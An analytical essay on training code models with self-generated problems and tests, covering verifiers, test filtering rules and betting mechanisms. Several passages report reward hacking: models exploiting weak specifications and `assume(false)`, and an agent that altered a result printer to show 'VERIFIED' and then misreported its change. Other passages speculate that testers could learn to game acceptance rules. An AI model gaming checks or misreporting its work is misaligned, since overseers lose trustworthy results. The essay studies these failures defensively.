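*Propose, Solve, Verify* reports a gain of up to 9.6 times in its abstract, the ratio of 36.78% to 3.83% on MBPP. With one attempt at each of the 78 problems, the model would solve about 29 instead of 3. But the 3.83% baseline is unusually weak. Prompting without any training scores higher, and the gain over it is 5.7 times.

Test-time training also lets the solver practise on the test problems and learn from its own accepted solutions to them. This is reasonable if the goal is to get programs that meet a given set of specifications, but it doesn't show how well the model handles new problems. The transfer results are better evidence of that. The proposer raised the transfer score by 2.3 times on MBPP and 1.5 times on HumanEval, which is still a substantial improvement for a method that took about a day on one machine with eight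 graphics processors.

The gains shrink when the model has more attempts. On Dafny2Verus, pass@10 was 80.06% with the proposer and about 63% for both baselines. Part of the improvement in pass@1 therefore probably comes from the model more reliably solving problems it could already solve occasionally.

### More questions and more rounds

Proposing more questions helped most on the problems that training started from. Increasing the number per round from 1,000 to 32,000 raised pass@1 after test-time training from 22.3% to 44.3% on MBPP and from 13.9% to 26.3% on HumanEval. In the transfer setting, an increase from 4,000 to 32,000 raised the MBPP score from 21.8% to 32.0% but left HumanEval at about 14%. The extra questions seem to have resembled MBPP more than HumanEval.

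Spreading a fixed number of questions over more rounds also helped. With 1,000 questions, pass@1 on Dafny2Verus was 21.0% after one round and 42.3% after five rounds of 200. More rounds let the proposer adjust to the solver, but they also give the solver more attempts at the original problems. Repeated training on those problems alone reached 34.46%, so some of the gain would probably have appeared without new questions.

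### What happened without proofs or difficulty labels

The next table shows pass@1 in percent after the researchers removed parts of the method. The MBPP and HumanEval figures are for the transfer setting.

| Version | Dafny2Verus | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 65.63 | 25.25 | 16.18 |
| Trains on all solutions, verified or not | 31.82 | 11.31 | 7.75 |
| No difficulty labels on the examples | 60.16 | 23.03 | 13.83 |
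| Same examples in every prompt | 54.95 | 20.28 | 14.25 |

Without verification, the scores fell by about half, to roughly what training on the seed problems alone achieved, or lower. The proposer's new problems helped little unless something checked the solutions.

Removing the difficulty labels lowered the average over all measures by only 5.6%, and three of the nine comparisons were not statistically significant. Showing the same examples in every prompt lowered the average by 10.6%. The proposer wrote about two and a half times as many distinct problems when the examples changed as when they stayed fixed. As in Absolute Zero and Self-play SWE-RL, varied tasks and reliable checking mattered more than the tasks' exact difficulty.

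The check for malformed specifications had no effect on the scores. Verus can never accept a solution to a malformed specification, so the check saves time. About half of the new specifications failed it, and keeping them would have roughly doubled the computation needed for solving. In the Absolute Zero experiments, by contrast, removing the check made training collapse.

### Specifications that ask too little

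A proof guarantees only that a program meets its specification. If a specification for finding the second-largest number omits some conditions, a useless program can satisfy the rest.

| Postcondition | Program that provably satisfies it |
|---|---|
| `true` | any program that finishes |
| The result occurs in the list | return the first number |
| The result occurs in the list and some number is larger | return the smallest number |

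The precondition can cause the same problem. If it is `false`, no input is permitted, and every program satisfies the specification. All of these specifications are well formed, and the filter in Propose, Solve, Verify checks only for that. A weak specification would then count as easy and add a useless program to the training set. The gains on MBPP and HumanEval suggest that enough of the proposer's specifications placed real requirements on the program, but the scores don't show how many failed to.

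Rewards can teach a model to look for such gaps. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 618 Dafny tasks, using a variant of GRPO. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. But one task required only that the answer not be negative, and the model returned 0. In another, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it. Tan inspected the outputs for only five held-out tasks, so the share of successes that relied on weak specifications is unknown.

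Tan then had another model rate the specifications in a larger collection and kept 1,149 of 2,334 tasks. On this stricter set, the held-out reward peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%. Training that allowed up to four attempts, with the verifier's error messages between attempts, raised the pass rate to 31.1%. The scores are lower partly because the filter removed the easiest tasks as well as closing loopholes.

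A model can pick up these tricks even without reward-based training. In *AlphaVerus*, Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024) had a model translate Dafny programs and their specifications into Verus, and used the accepted translations as examples in later prompts. This system also produced the seed problems for Propose, Solve, Verify. When the researchers switched off its filters, the model at first wrote one program containing `assume(false)`, a debugging statement that makes the verifier treat a falsehood as true. Any claim follows from a falsehood, so the program passed and became an example, and the model soon used the statement everywhere. After the researchers blocked it, the model began writing trivial specifications. Weak specifications could spread through the proposer's prompts in Propose, Solve, Verify in the same way.

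In one of AlphaVerus's filters, an adversarial "exploit model" tries to satisfy each specification with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty list. The system discards the specification if any attempt passes. This should catch all three rows of the table above. It would probably miss a specification that requires the second number of the sorted list, which wrongly gives 5 for `[5, 5, 3]` but can't be satisfied by a trivial program. A separate filter compares each translation with the original program and might detect the difference, but a newly invented specification has no original to compare against.

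Simpler filters catch fewer errors. *SpecRL* (2026), which trains models to write specifications, gives no reward for empty conditions such as `ensures true` or `requires false`. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex made a subtler error when formalising a contest problem about pairs of numbers with no common factor above 1. Its specification ruled out only pairs in which both numbers are even, so it accepted (3, 6).

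### Bugs in the verifier

Even with a perfect specification, an accepted program can be wrong if the verifier has a bug. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, points out that Verus relies on z3's results and on its own translation of the program into formulas, rather than checking a proof itself. When z3 returns "satisfiable", it can supply values that anyone can check, but it supplies nothing to inspect when it returns "unsatisfiable", the result that makes Verus accept a program.

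Other researchers had already found dozens of soundness bugs in z3, and Philipp's project found more. In one, the input requires that a set B contain only numbers from 0 to 3, that it contain 0, and that the union of B with itself have four members. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} meets all three conditions, but z3 returns "unsatisfiable". Verus never produces formulas of this kind, so a model could not use that bug to get a program accepted. But the project's version of Verus had three known bugs of its own, each of which let it accept a false postcondition in ordinary code. An agent rewarded for passing the verifier could learn to exploit such bugs, as other agents learned to tamper with tests.

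### Certificates that a small program can check

Philipp's remedy is to make z3 justify each "unsatisfiable" with a certificate, a list of small steps that a much simpler program can check. Suppose two yes-or-no variables, x and y, must satisfy four conditions:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate needs two steps. First, conditions 1 and 2 imply x, because if x were false, y would have to be both true and false. Second, with x true, y would have to be both true and false to satisfy conditions 3 and 4, which is a contradiction. Each step lists the conditions it uses, so the checker can confirm it without searching for a proof.

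AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the checkers and the proofs that the checkers are correct. For most formulas, two separately written checkers both had to accept the certificate. These checkers and a special one for 16 formulas about computer arithmetic certified all 3,726 formulas that Verus produced for 20 Rust packages. Checking took about as long as the original verification. The packages were the project's own examples and the checkers, so the result doesn't show how much outside code the method could handle.

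A certificate proves that z3's result for the formula is correct, but not that the formula describes the program. The project also checks the last step of Verus's translation, but has to trust the earlier ones. The three known bugs in Verus occur in those earlier steps and lead to formulas that really are unsatisfiable, so the system certifies the wrong result. Philipp argues that a checker independent of Verus protects the project's own certificates from these bugs. A coding agent trained with Verus as its judge would not have this protection.

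### The weaker link

Philipp also planted defects to see which safeguards would stop them. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the ordinary tools around them failed in six places. One tool blocked agents' ordinary edits to approved specifications but let them change the same files with shell commands. Another defect left the proof intact but changed the unverified function that prints the result, so it could print "VERIFIED" for a rejected certificate. An agent had made that change during an earlier trial and reported that it had created nothing. After repairs, the tools stopped every planted defect, but they still run under the same user account as the agents, so an agent could find another way around them.

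Philipp concludes that the specifications, and the tools that protect them, remain "the weaker link". Locking a specification stops an agent from weakening it but doesn't make it right. A specification can also permit behaviour that nobody wanted. The specification for Philipp's certificate checker requires that whatever the checker accepts be correct, so a checker that secretly copied its input elsewhere would still satisfy it. Similarly, a program could satisfy the postcondition by returning the correct second-largest number and still leak the list.

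People therefore still have to review the specifications, which in Philipp's project come to about 2,500 lines, plus a second version of about the same length for Verus. This is much less than the roughly 130,000 lines of proofs and code that the agents wrote, but even short specifications are hard to get right. The specification of Verus's intermediate language went through six reviews by other agents before Philipp's project adopted it, and it failed four of them, even though the validation tool had reported complete success in every round.

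## Judging tests by how many programs fail them

When a program fails a test, a reference solution or a formal specification can show whether the program is wrong. Most requests for software include only a description in words, so if a model-written program fails a model-written test, either could be wrong.

In this situation, a single failure is mainly evidence against the test. Suppose a program has an 80% chance of being correct and a test has a 40% chance of being valid. Suppose also that a correct program fails every invalid test, while a wrong program fails half of the valid tests and 90% of the invalid ones. If the program fails the test, the chance that it is correct drops only from 80% to 76%, but the chance that the test is valid drops from 40% to 6%. *BACE* (2026) builds on this kind of reasoning by giving every program a probability of being correct and every test a probability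 of being valid, and updating both as results come in.

Running many programs on many tests gives more evidence, recorded in a table of passes and failures often called a pass matrix. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) names two earlier methods, CodeT and B4, that used such a matrix to choose a program without knowing which programs or tests were right. *ACES* (2026) distinguishes informative tests, which a correct program passes and a wrong one fails, from misleading tests, where the reverse happens. When every test counts equally, one misleading test cancels out one informative test.

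Training on such a matrix is also difficult because the programs and tests keep changing. *ZeroCoder* (2026) trains a coder and a tester with no trusted solutions or tests. At first, its tester writes tests that hardly separate good programs from bad ones, and the rule for selecting programs can drift as the coder and tester change.

### ACE: looking for crashes

*ACE* (Huang, Yu and Wei, 2026) has one model alternate between a solver that writes programs and an adversary that writes inputs meant to make them crash or run forever. The adversary doesn't have to supply expected outputs, so it can use large or strange inputs whose correct outputs it could not work out. Tests with expected outputs had become less useful as the solver improved, because most of its programs soon passed them.

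Training lasts five rounds and uses about 4,500 contest problems. For each problem, the solver writes 16 programs and the adversary writes 16 inputs. The system runs every program on every input and sorts the inputs by the results:

- If all the programs finish normally, the input is undesirable.
- If some finish and others fail, the input is desirable.
- If all of them fail, the system discards the input, which probably breaks the rules of the problem.

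A training method called Kahneman–Tversky optimization then makes the adversary more likely to generate desirable inputs and less likely to generate undesirable ones. The adversary gets no reward for an input that crashes every program, and it is penalized for one that no program fails.

The abstract describes supervision "derived solely from execution outcomes", but for the solver those outcomes include the dataset's own tests, which come with correct outputs. A program can enter the solver's training set only if it passes at least 80% of these trusted tests and survives at least 30% of the adversary's inputs. The system then ranks the remaining programs by

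score = 0.6 × share of trusted tests passed + 0.4 × share of adversarial inputs survived

and fine-tunes the solver on at most two of the 16. ACE needs no reference solution, but it does need somebody to have supplied correct answers.

It needs them because crashing is a poor guide to correctness. The faulty sorting program gives a wrong answer on `[5, 5, 3]` but doesn't crash, so the adversary gets no credit for the input. On `[4, 4]`, the faulty program returns 4, whereas a correct program that removes the duplicates and then takes the second number crashes. Because only some programs fail on this invalid input, it looks like a good test, and it counts against the correct programs. Huang and colleagues state that the system discards inputs that violate the specification, but they don't explain how it recognises the ones that only some programs fail on.

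Such inputs can put a faulty program ahead of a correct one. A correct program that passes every trusted test but crashes on 4 of the 16 adversarial inputs scores 0.90, while a program that fails a tenth of the trusted tests and never crashes scores 0.94.

### What ACE gained

The table gives pass@1 in percent. ReasonFlux-Coder is the family of models trained with CURE, which rewards a tester for separating correct programs from wrong ones.

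| Model | MBPP | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, untrained | 25.6 | 41.7 | 32.4 |
| ReasonFlux-Coder-4B | 33.3 | 24.0 | 33.2 |
| ACE, 4 billion parameters | 35.8 | 46.7 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 24.1 | 23.2 | 30.4 |
| ReasonFlux-Coder-7B | 29.5 | 26.4 | 33.5 |
| ACE, 7 billion parameters | 28.8 | 29.3 | 38.9 |

ACE scored 4.7 to 10.2 points higher than the untrained models. Its advantage over the earlier kind of training is less clear. Huang and colleagues write that ACE beats it on MBPP at both sizes, but in their table the larger ACE model is 0.7 points behind. On CodeContests, ACE leads the smaller ReasonFlux model by 22.7 points, but that model also scores far below the untrained model that ACE started from, so the gap probably has more to do with different starting models or settings than with the training method.

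Huang and colleagues also tested the smaller model with parts of ACE removed. When a generator with no aim of breaking programs wrote the tests, pass@1 on CodeContests fell from 34.8% to 30.7%. When the adversary wrote the tests but did not learn from the results, pass@1 fell to 24.9%. An untrained adversary was worse than no adversary, perhaps because it produced more invalid inputs. These figures may be unreliable, because the full model scores 34.8% in this experiment and 46.7% in the main one, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. No version left out the generated inputs altogether, so it is also unclear how much they add to plain fine-tuning on programs that pass the trusted tests.

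### EvolveCoder: tests that split the pool

Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EvolveCoder*, keep expected outputs and filter the tests with a large pool of programs. They took about 30,000 programming problems from public collections and had GPT-4.1 mini rewrite each as a harder exercise with about 20 tests, so the original solution may no longer fit the problem. For each exercise, eight models then wrote eight programs each, giving a fixed pool of 64.

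Over three further rounds, a model added tests in two ways. In the first, it saw the two most successful programs and three that disagreed strongly with one another, and wrote tests for cases that the existing suite missed. In the second, it saw five programs with nearly identical results and had to write tests that at least one program would pass and at least one would fail. More of the tests written the second way survived the later filtering.

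The filter removes any test that fewer than 10% of the programs pass, on the assumption that the test is probably wrong. It also limits how many tests can produce the same pattern of passes and failures. Finally, it drops exercises with fewer than five remaining tests and exercises that more than 60 of the 64 programs solve.

A 10% threshold catches impossible tests but lets through tests based on a common mistake. Suppose 44 of the 64 programs find the second-largest distinct number correctly and 20 don't remove duplicates. The 44 programs pass the test "`[5, 5, 3]` gives 3", and the other 20 pass "`[5, 5, 3]` gives 5". The filter can keep both tests, although no program can pass both. On a very hard exercise, the filter can also throw away a valid test. If only five programs are correct and the other 59 fail the test, its pass rate is 8%, which is below the threshold.

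The share of programs that passed every test fell from 43.80% to 31.22% over the rounds. Either harder tests or incorrect ones would cause this. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity and consider training results better evidence. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on the tests from each round. The last column averages five scores from four programming benchmarks.

| Tests used for training | Exercises | Tests per exercise | Average score |
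|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 44.8 |
| Initial tests | 18,803 | 10.76 | 46.6 |
| After round 1 | 20,867 | 20.87 | 47.2 |
| After round 2 | 21,412 | 28.39 | 48.5 |
| After round 3 | 21,642 | 35.04 | 49.0 |

The new tests added 2.4 points to the 1.8 gained from the initial ones. Later rounds also had more exercises, which may account for a little of the added gain. The steady improvement would be surprising if a large share of the new tests had been wrong, since tests that reject correct programs did so much harm in the audit of SWE-Gym. Still, Ruan and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the tests are correct.

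### The Dixit rule

A 2026 proposal requires much stronger agreement to accept a test. Several coders write programs from the same specification, and several testers propose tests. A test joins the suite only if at least 60% of the coders pass it and at least one fails. The rule comes from Dixit, a party game in which a player gives a clue to a picture and scores only if some, but not all, of the others guess it.

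A script with no AI in it runs the process. Each agent works in its own sandbox and sees the specification, but nobody tells it that other agents exist or that anything depends on a rule. Coders and testers don't see each other's work.

Suppose there are five coders. Four have written correct programs for the second-largest distinct number, and one has forgotten to remove duplicates. A round could go as follows:

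1. A tester proposes "`[1, 2, 3]` gives 2". The script runs the test 20 times on each program and counts even one failed run as a failure. All five programs pass, so the script replies that the test was slightly too simple and asks for something more demanding.
2. The tester proposes "`[5, 5, 3]` gives 3". Four programs pass and one fails, so the script keeps the test.
3. A second tester has misread the specification and proposes "`[5, 5, 3]` gives 5", which only one program passes. Its next test is impossible. After two tests in a row that are too hard, the script suspends this tester. It tries the tests again in later rounds, in case they were valid and the coders had not yet caught up.
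4. The coder with the faulty program learns only that it fails a numbered test. It has to reread the specification and find the mistake.
5. When all five programs pass the whole suite, the next round begins.

When a tester's attempts go badly, the script can also restore its conversation to a point before the failures, so that the tester does not continue from a long record of its own mistakes. It can do the same for a coder when repeated repairs fail. A human steps in if a coder still cannot pass the suite, if every tester is suspended, or if nobody can find another test that divides the coders.

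The three methods draw the line in different places. For ACE, "pass" in this table means only that the program finishes normally.

| Programs that pass the test | ACE | EvolveCoder | Dixit rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | discards it | removes it | too hard |
| Some, but under 10% | desirable | removes it | too hard |
| 10% to just under 60% | desirable | can keep it | too hard |
| 60% or more, but not nearly all | desirable | can keep it | keeps it |
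| All | undesirable | removes it | too easy |

The Dixit rule is the strictest of the three about wrong tests, but it also rejects valid tests that most coders fail, which are often the most useful. Hiding the programs also has a drawback, since the coder in the Code-A1 experiments improved less when the tester could not read its programs. It is unknown whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, because the proposal includes no experiments and the first ones were still being prepared when it was written.

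### When a majority is right

The Dixit rule depends on the assumption that most coders will be right. If five coders each have an 80% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

0.8^5 + 5 × 0.8^4 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8^3 × 0.2^2 ≈ 0.94

The majority is therefore right 94% of the time. If the five coders share every error, they are all right or all wrong together, so the majority is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single coder.

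Real coders lie somewhere in between. Suppose one task in ten misleads all five coders, and on the rest they make independent errors, with each coder still right 80% of the time overall. The majority is then right about 89% of the time. If the same tasks also misled any added coders, the majority could never be right more than 90% of the time, whereas with 25 fully independent coders it would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

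Voting also lowers accuracy on tasks that most coders get wrong. If each of five independent coders has a 40% chance of being right, a majority will be right only 32% of the time.

The calculation leaves out another advantage of independent mistakes. A wrong test can enter the suite only if most coders produce the same wrong answer, and wrong programs often give different ones. But models' wrong answers often coincide. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one large collection of benchmarks, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

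Now suppose three of the five coders overlook the word "distinct". The wrong test, "`[5, 5, 3]` gives 5", passes on three programs and fails on two, so the script keeps it. The right test, "`[5, 5, 3]` gives 3", passes on only two, so the script rejects it as too hard. The two correct coders then have to change their programs until they pass the wrong test. If they succeed, all five programs contain the same fault, and no disagreement remains that could reveal it. If they can't, the script calls a human, who may notice that the test is wrong.

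*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much accuracy a vote can lose in this way. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the legal questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The questions were multiple choice, which makes coincidental agreement more likely than in programming.

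### How often programs fail together

Engineers have studied the same assumption for decades in N-version programming, where several teams write a program independently and the majority output is used. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers implement a specification for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

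*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, varying the agent software, the model and the programming language. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed an initial screen of 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million random inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

Many of these failures came from one geometry mistake. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but several agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, while the circle through all three has a radius of 13. The mistake appeared across agents and in all three programming languages, so using different tools did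 not prevent it.

Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues tried every group of three programs. The average fell from 387 failures per million inputs for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. More than half of the single-program failures came from one very poor program, which two better ones can easily outvote. Voting is less effective against mistakes that programs share, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times per million inputs.

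*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem more broadly, with twelve models and 224 contest problems. Majority votes among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent errors would have produced. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure was 24%. In the earlier example, those fractions would give a correct majority about 86% of the time with mixed models and 83% with a single model, instead of the 94% expected if errors were independent. These are rough estimates, because the tasks and the measure of reliability differ.

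Two of their findings matter especially for the Dixit rule. Programs' failures were more strongly correlated on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which good testers target. Varying the prompt also did very little to make the errors differ, even when a prompt asked for an unconventional solution. A developer who wants independent coders therefore needs different models, and even then the errors will overlap. The best single model, with a reliability of 0.98, did better than any combination.

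Nogueira and colleagues' experiments were limited because they did not include the largest models available. Stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, so voting may become more useful as models improve, although better models also leave fewer errors for it to correct.

### Whether hiding the game removes the incentive

The Dixit proposal hides the rule from agents so that they have no score to pursue. An agent that doesn't know a test must pass some coders' programs and fail others cannot deliberately write a test to do that. This is the opposite of giving agents an explicit stake in the result, and it may well reduce scheming by agents that reason about how their work will be judged.

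However, selection works even if the agent does not know the rule. The programs in Arcuri's experiments had no information about their scores, yet evolution still found programs that earned partial credit without sorting anything. The script in the Dixit design also selects, because it continues conversations that produce acceptable tests and rolls back others. As long as the models stay fixed, this pressure acts only within one task. If developers later train the models on the conversations the script kept, the models will become more likely to repeat whatever got a test accepted, whether or not the prompt mentions a game.

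ACE is a close parallel. The solver's prompt is only to write a correct program, with no mention of an adversary. Huang and colleagues still warn that training could teach the solver to write code that catches every error and continues, which hides crashes without fixing anything. They do not report seeing this.

A trained tester could learn to write tests that fail at random. The script's 20 repetitions stop tests that fail often, because if a test fails in a third of its runs, a program has only about a 0.03% chance of passing all 20. But if the test fails in 1.5% of its runs, each program has about a 74% chance of passing all 20. With five correct programs, such a test would meet the Dixit rule about 66% of the time and would reveal nothing about the programs. An agent that doesn't know the rule is unlikely to choose that failure rate on purpose, but training could move it there by rewarding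 tests that happen to meet the rule.

The incentive becomes worse as the coders improve. Once all five programs meet the specification, every valid test passes on all of them, and the rule rejects it as too easy. Only invalid tests can still divide the coders, such as tests that fail at random or require behavior the specification leaves open. If three programs return 4 on `[4, 4]` and two report an error, the test "`[4, 4]` gives 4" qualifies, and the other two coders must adopt an arbitrary choice. A tester trained on acceptance alone would then earn rewards only for tests like these. ACE's adversary has the same problem because it gets credit only when some program fails.

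Even when the agents are kept apart so that they can't agree on a strategy, they can still make the same assumption. The proposal relies on agents that cannot communicate converging on the specification, but they can also converge on a mistake that is common in the training data. Agreement on that mistake would look exactly like agreement on the specification, and only a check from outside the group could distinguish the two.

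## Betting on whether a program is correct

A tester that isn't penalized for false alarms can report a bug in every program. A wager discourages this by making an agent state how confident it is and lose its stake if it is wrong. Wagers are most useful when nobody has found a counterexample yet. Once a tester has an input that breaks the program, anyone can run it to confirm the bug, so no bet is needed.

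Suppose a coder has written a program to find the second-largest distinct number, and somebody outside the game holds tests that no agent can read. The agents read the specification and the program, then bet on whether the program will pass all the tests. The test results settle the bets.

Betting still needs hidden tests to settle who was right, but the bets give an early estimate of whether a program is correct. If an expert can check only 5 of 100 programs, chosen at random after the betting, the agents have a reason to bet carefully on all 100, and their bets provide an estimate for the other 95.

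### Even odds and the quadratic score

At even odds, an agent wins its stake if it is right and loses it if it is wrong. If the agent believes that the program will pass with probability q and stakes w on a pass, its average gain is w(2q − 1), which is 0.1w when q is 0.55 and 0.9w when q is 0.95. Both gains grow with w, so a risk-neutral agent, one that cares only about its average gain, stakes everything in either case. Its bet therefore shows whether q is above or below one half, but not by how much.

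Under the quadratic score, also called the Brier score, the agent reports a probability instead of choosing a stake. If it reports r as the chance of a pass, it earns 1 − (1 − r)² when the program passes and 1 − r² when the program fails. The table gives the scores for an agent that actually believes the chance of a pass is 0.7.

| Reported chance of a pass | Score if the program passes | Score if it fails | Average at a belief of 0.7 |
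|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.70 |

For any belief q, the average score is 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)². Only the last term depends on the report r, and it is zero only when r equals q. Reporting the actual belief is therefore the single best choice, which makes the score "strictly proper".

An agent that honestly reports its beliefs can still be wrong. If it believes each program has a 0.9 chance of passing but only half pass, it will report 0.9 and its average score will be 0.59, whereas reporting 0.5 would average 0.75. Reinforcement learning could use that difference to correct the agent's beliefs.

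### Finding somebody to bet against

The designer has to supply the reward behind a score. Bets between agents are zero-sum and need no reward from the designer, but agents may refuse to bet. Suppose the coder believes that its program has an 80% chance of passing, and the tester offers to bet on failure at even odds. The coder should refuse, even though its own estimate favors the bet, because the offer is evidence of a bug. A sensible tester makes the offer only if it thinks the program is more likely to fail than pass, perhaps because it has noticed a problem on the input `[5, 5, 3]`.

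Economists have proved "no-trade" theorems showing that rational agents who start from the same beliefs, and who know the others are rational, will not bet purely against one another, even if each has private information.

A subsidised market maker gets around this by always offering to trade and accepting a limited loss. In the usual version, the logarithmic market scoring rule, agents buy "pass" and "fail" shares, each of which pays one coin if it turns out right. If agents have bought x pass shares and y fail shares, the next buyer pays the resulting increase in

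C = b × ln(e^(x/b) + e^(y/b))

The constant b determines how much money it takes to move the price. With b at 100 and no shares sold, the price of a pass share starts at 0.5 coins. An agent that thinks the program has an 80% chance of passing should buy until the price reaches 0.8, which takes about 139 shares and 92 coins. It gains 47 coins if the program passes and loses 92 if it fails, so it expects to gain about 19 coins on average. Any further share would cost more than the agent thinks it is worth, so the final price matches its estimate. The market maker loses at most b × ln 2, or about 69 coins, however many agents trade.

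The market price should combine what different agents know, but this can fail. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) gave three AI traders private clues that together determined the answer to a yes-or-no question unrelated to code. Over 1,772 markets, the median final price for the right answer was close to 1 in the two easier arrangements, 0.73 in a harder one and 0.5 in the hardest, where traders had to reason in several steps about what the others knew. Newer models did better in all but the hardest arrangement.

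The traders could also post public messages, which in 99% of markets were much shorter on average than their private notes. Galanis interprets this as hoarding information. A tester in a market on programs has the same motive to keep a counterexample secret until it has finished buying fail shares. The coder would learn from the falling price that its program is in doubt, but not where the fault is.

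### A pilot with imaginary coins

In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, Todasco (2025) had language models bet on other models' answers to 100 mathematics and logic questions, such as whether a large number is prime. None of the questions involved code. Six models answered the questions, and three others predicted which answers would be right. In half of the runs, the predictors started with a million imaginary coins and also staked between 1 and 100,000 of them on each prediction at even odds. They learned the results after every 25 questions.

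Predictions were right 81.5% of the time with betting and 79.1% without it. With nine runs of each kind, chance could explain the difference (p = .089). From the first round to the last, the betting runs improved by 12.0 points and the others by 2.9, but the betting runs had started 4.1 points lower.

Neither group did especially well. Four of the six answering models were right on at least 90% of the questions, and the other two were right on 22% and 38%. A fixed rule that always predicted success for the four strong models and failure for the two weak ones would have been right 86% of the time. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from learning which models were weak, with little judgement of individual questions.

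The stakes were more informative than the small gain in accuracy suggests:

| Stake in coins | Number of bets | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001 to 10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001 to 40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| Over 40,000 | 170 | 98.8% |

This seems to contradict the argument that stakes at even odds don't show how confident an agent is. A shortage of coins probably explains this. The first million coins had to cover 150 bets, so even a risk-neutral agent had to save its largest stakes for the predictions it was surest of. The stakes therefore rank the predictions by confidence but don't give a probability for any of them.

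### Confidence when a model has a side

A coder betting on its own program has a stake in the answer it judges, unlike the predictors in the pilot. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) measured confidence in a comparable situation. Ten models held 60 debates on six policy motions, none about code. After each speech, both sides privately gave their chance of winning as a "bet" from 0 to 100.

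Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' confidence that they will win should average 50%. It averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and rose to 83.3% by the end, even though each side had read the other's arguments by then. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished with confidence of 75% or more. When models debated copies of themselves and knew that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their average confidence still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%.

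If coders and testers behave in the same way, they will readily accept bets that they should refuse according to the no-trade argument, and their stakes will partly measure their attachment to a side. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the experiment did not train them to bet, so the result is little evidence of what they could learn from a strictly proper score.

### WALLA: wagers as weights

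*Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (Luo, Pennock and Wang, 2026) uses wagers to decide how much weight each model's prediction gets in a combined forecast. Its method, WALLA, modifies an older one that pays each agent its wager times the difference between its score and the weighted average of all scores. An agent that expects to beat that average does best with the largest permitted wager, and any other agent does best with none, so the wager again reveals very little.

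In WALLA, an agent with score s and wager w receives

payout = w × (s − b − c × w)

Here c is a constant that penalizes large wagers, and b is a "leave-one-out" baseline, calculated only from the other agents' predictions and wagers. Suppose an agent expects a score of 0.79 and a baseline of 0.70, and c is 0.1. Its expected payout is 0.09w − 0.1w², which is highest at a wager of 0.45. In general, the best wager is the expected advantage divided by 2c, or zero if the agent expects to score below the baseline. The wager therefore measures how much an agent expects to beat the baseline by, rather than how sure it is about the program. If every agent is certain that a program passes, none has an advantage, so the best wager for each is zero.

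The leave-one-out baseline also encourages honesty, because an agent's report changes its own score but not the baseline. With a strictly proper score, an agent therefore does best by reporting its true belief, whatever the others do and whatever it wagers. Luo and colleagues prove that this holds even for agents that revise their beliefs after seeing other reports, which the older method couldn't guarantee.

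WALLA I uses the average of the other agents' scores as its baseline, while WALLA II averages their predictions and uses the score of that average. The choice matters when the other agents disagree. Suppose two agents with equal wagers put the chance of a pass at 0.2 and 0.8. Whether the program passes or fails, one scores 0.36 and the other 0.96, for an average of 0.66. A third agent that reports 0.5 always scores 0.75, so under WALLA I it can make a guaranteed profit with a small wager, without having read the program. Under WALLA II, the baseline is the score for the average prediction of 0.5, which is also 0.75, so the agent makes no profit. The drawback of WALLA II is that an agent's expected payout can rise when a rival's prediction improves.

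Both versions can pay out more than they take in, but the loss has a limit that does not depend on the number of agents. With scores between 0 and 1 and c at 0.1, the limit is 2.5 per question.

The experiments used multiple-choice questions, mostly medical or general knowledge, and an artificial forecasting task, again with no code. Training left the models' answers fixed and changed only a small added network that set each model's wager based on its internal state. In one test, four copies of a model answered questions about medical research, and one copy, chosen at random, also received the relevant abstract. A plain average of the four was right 71.7% of the time. WALLA I was right 87.0% of the time, close to the 87.8% of a central system that could read every copy's internal state. The benefit was smaller when the pool contained four different models and none had extra information. WALLA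 I scored 81.2% on medical exam questions, against 79.8% for the best single model, and 86.8% on general knowledge, slightly below the best model's 87.2%.

WALLA would therefore be most promising for programs if agents knew different things, for instance if only one could run the code. Even then, agents would learn when to trust their judgement of a program, but a coder would not learn to write a better one.

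### Markets made of copies

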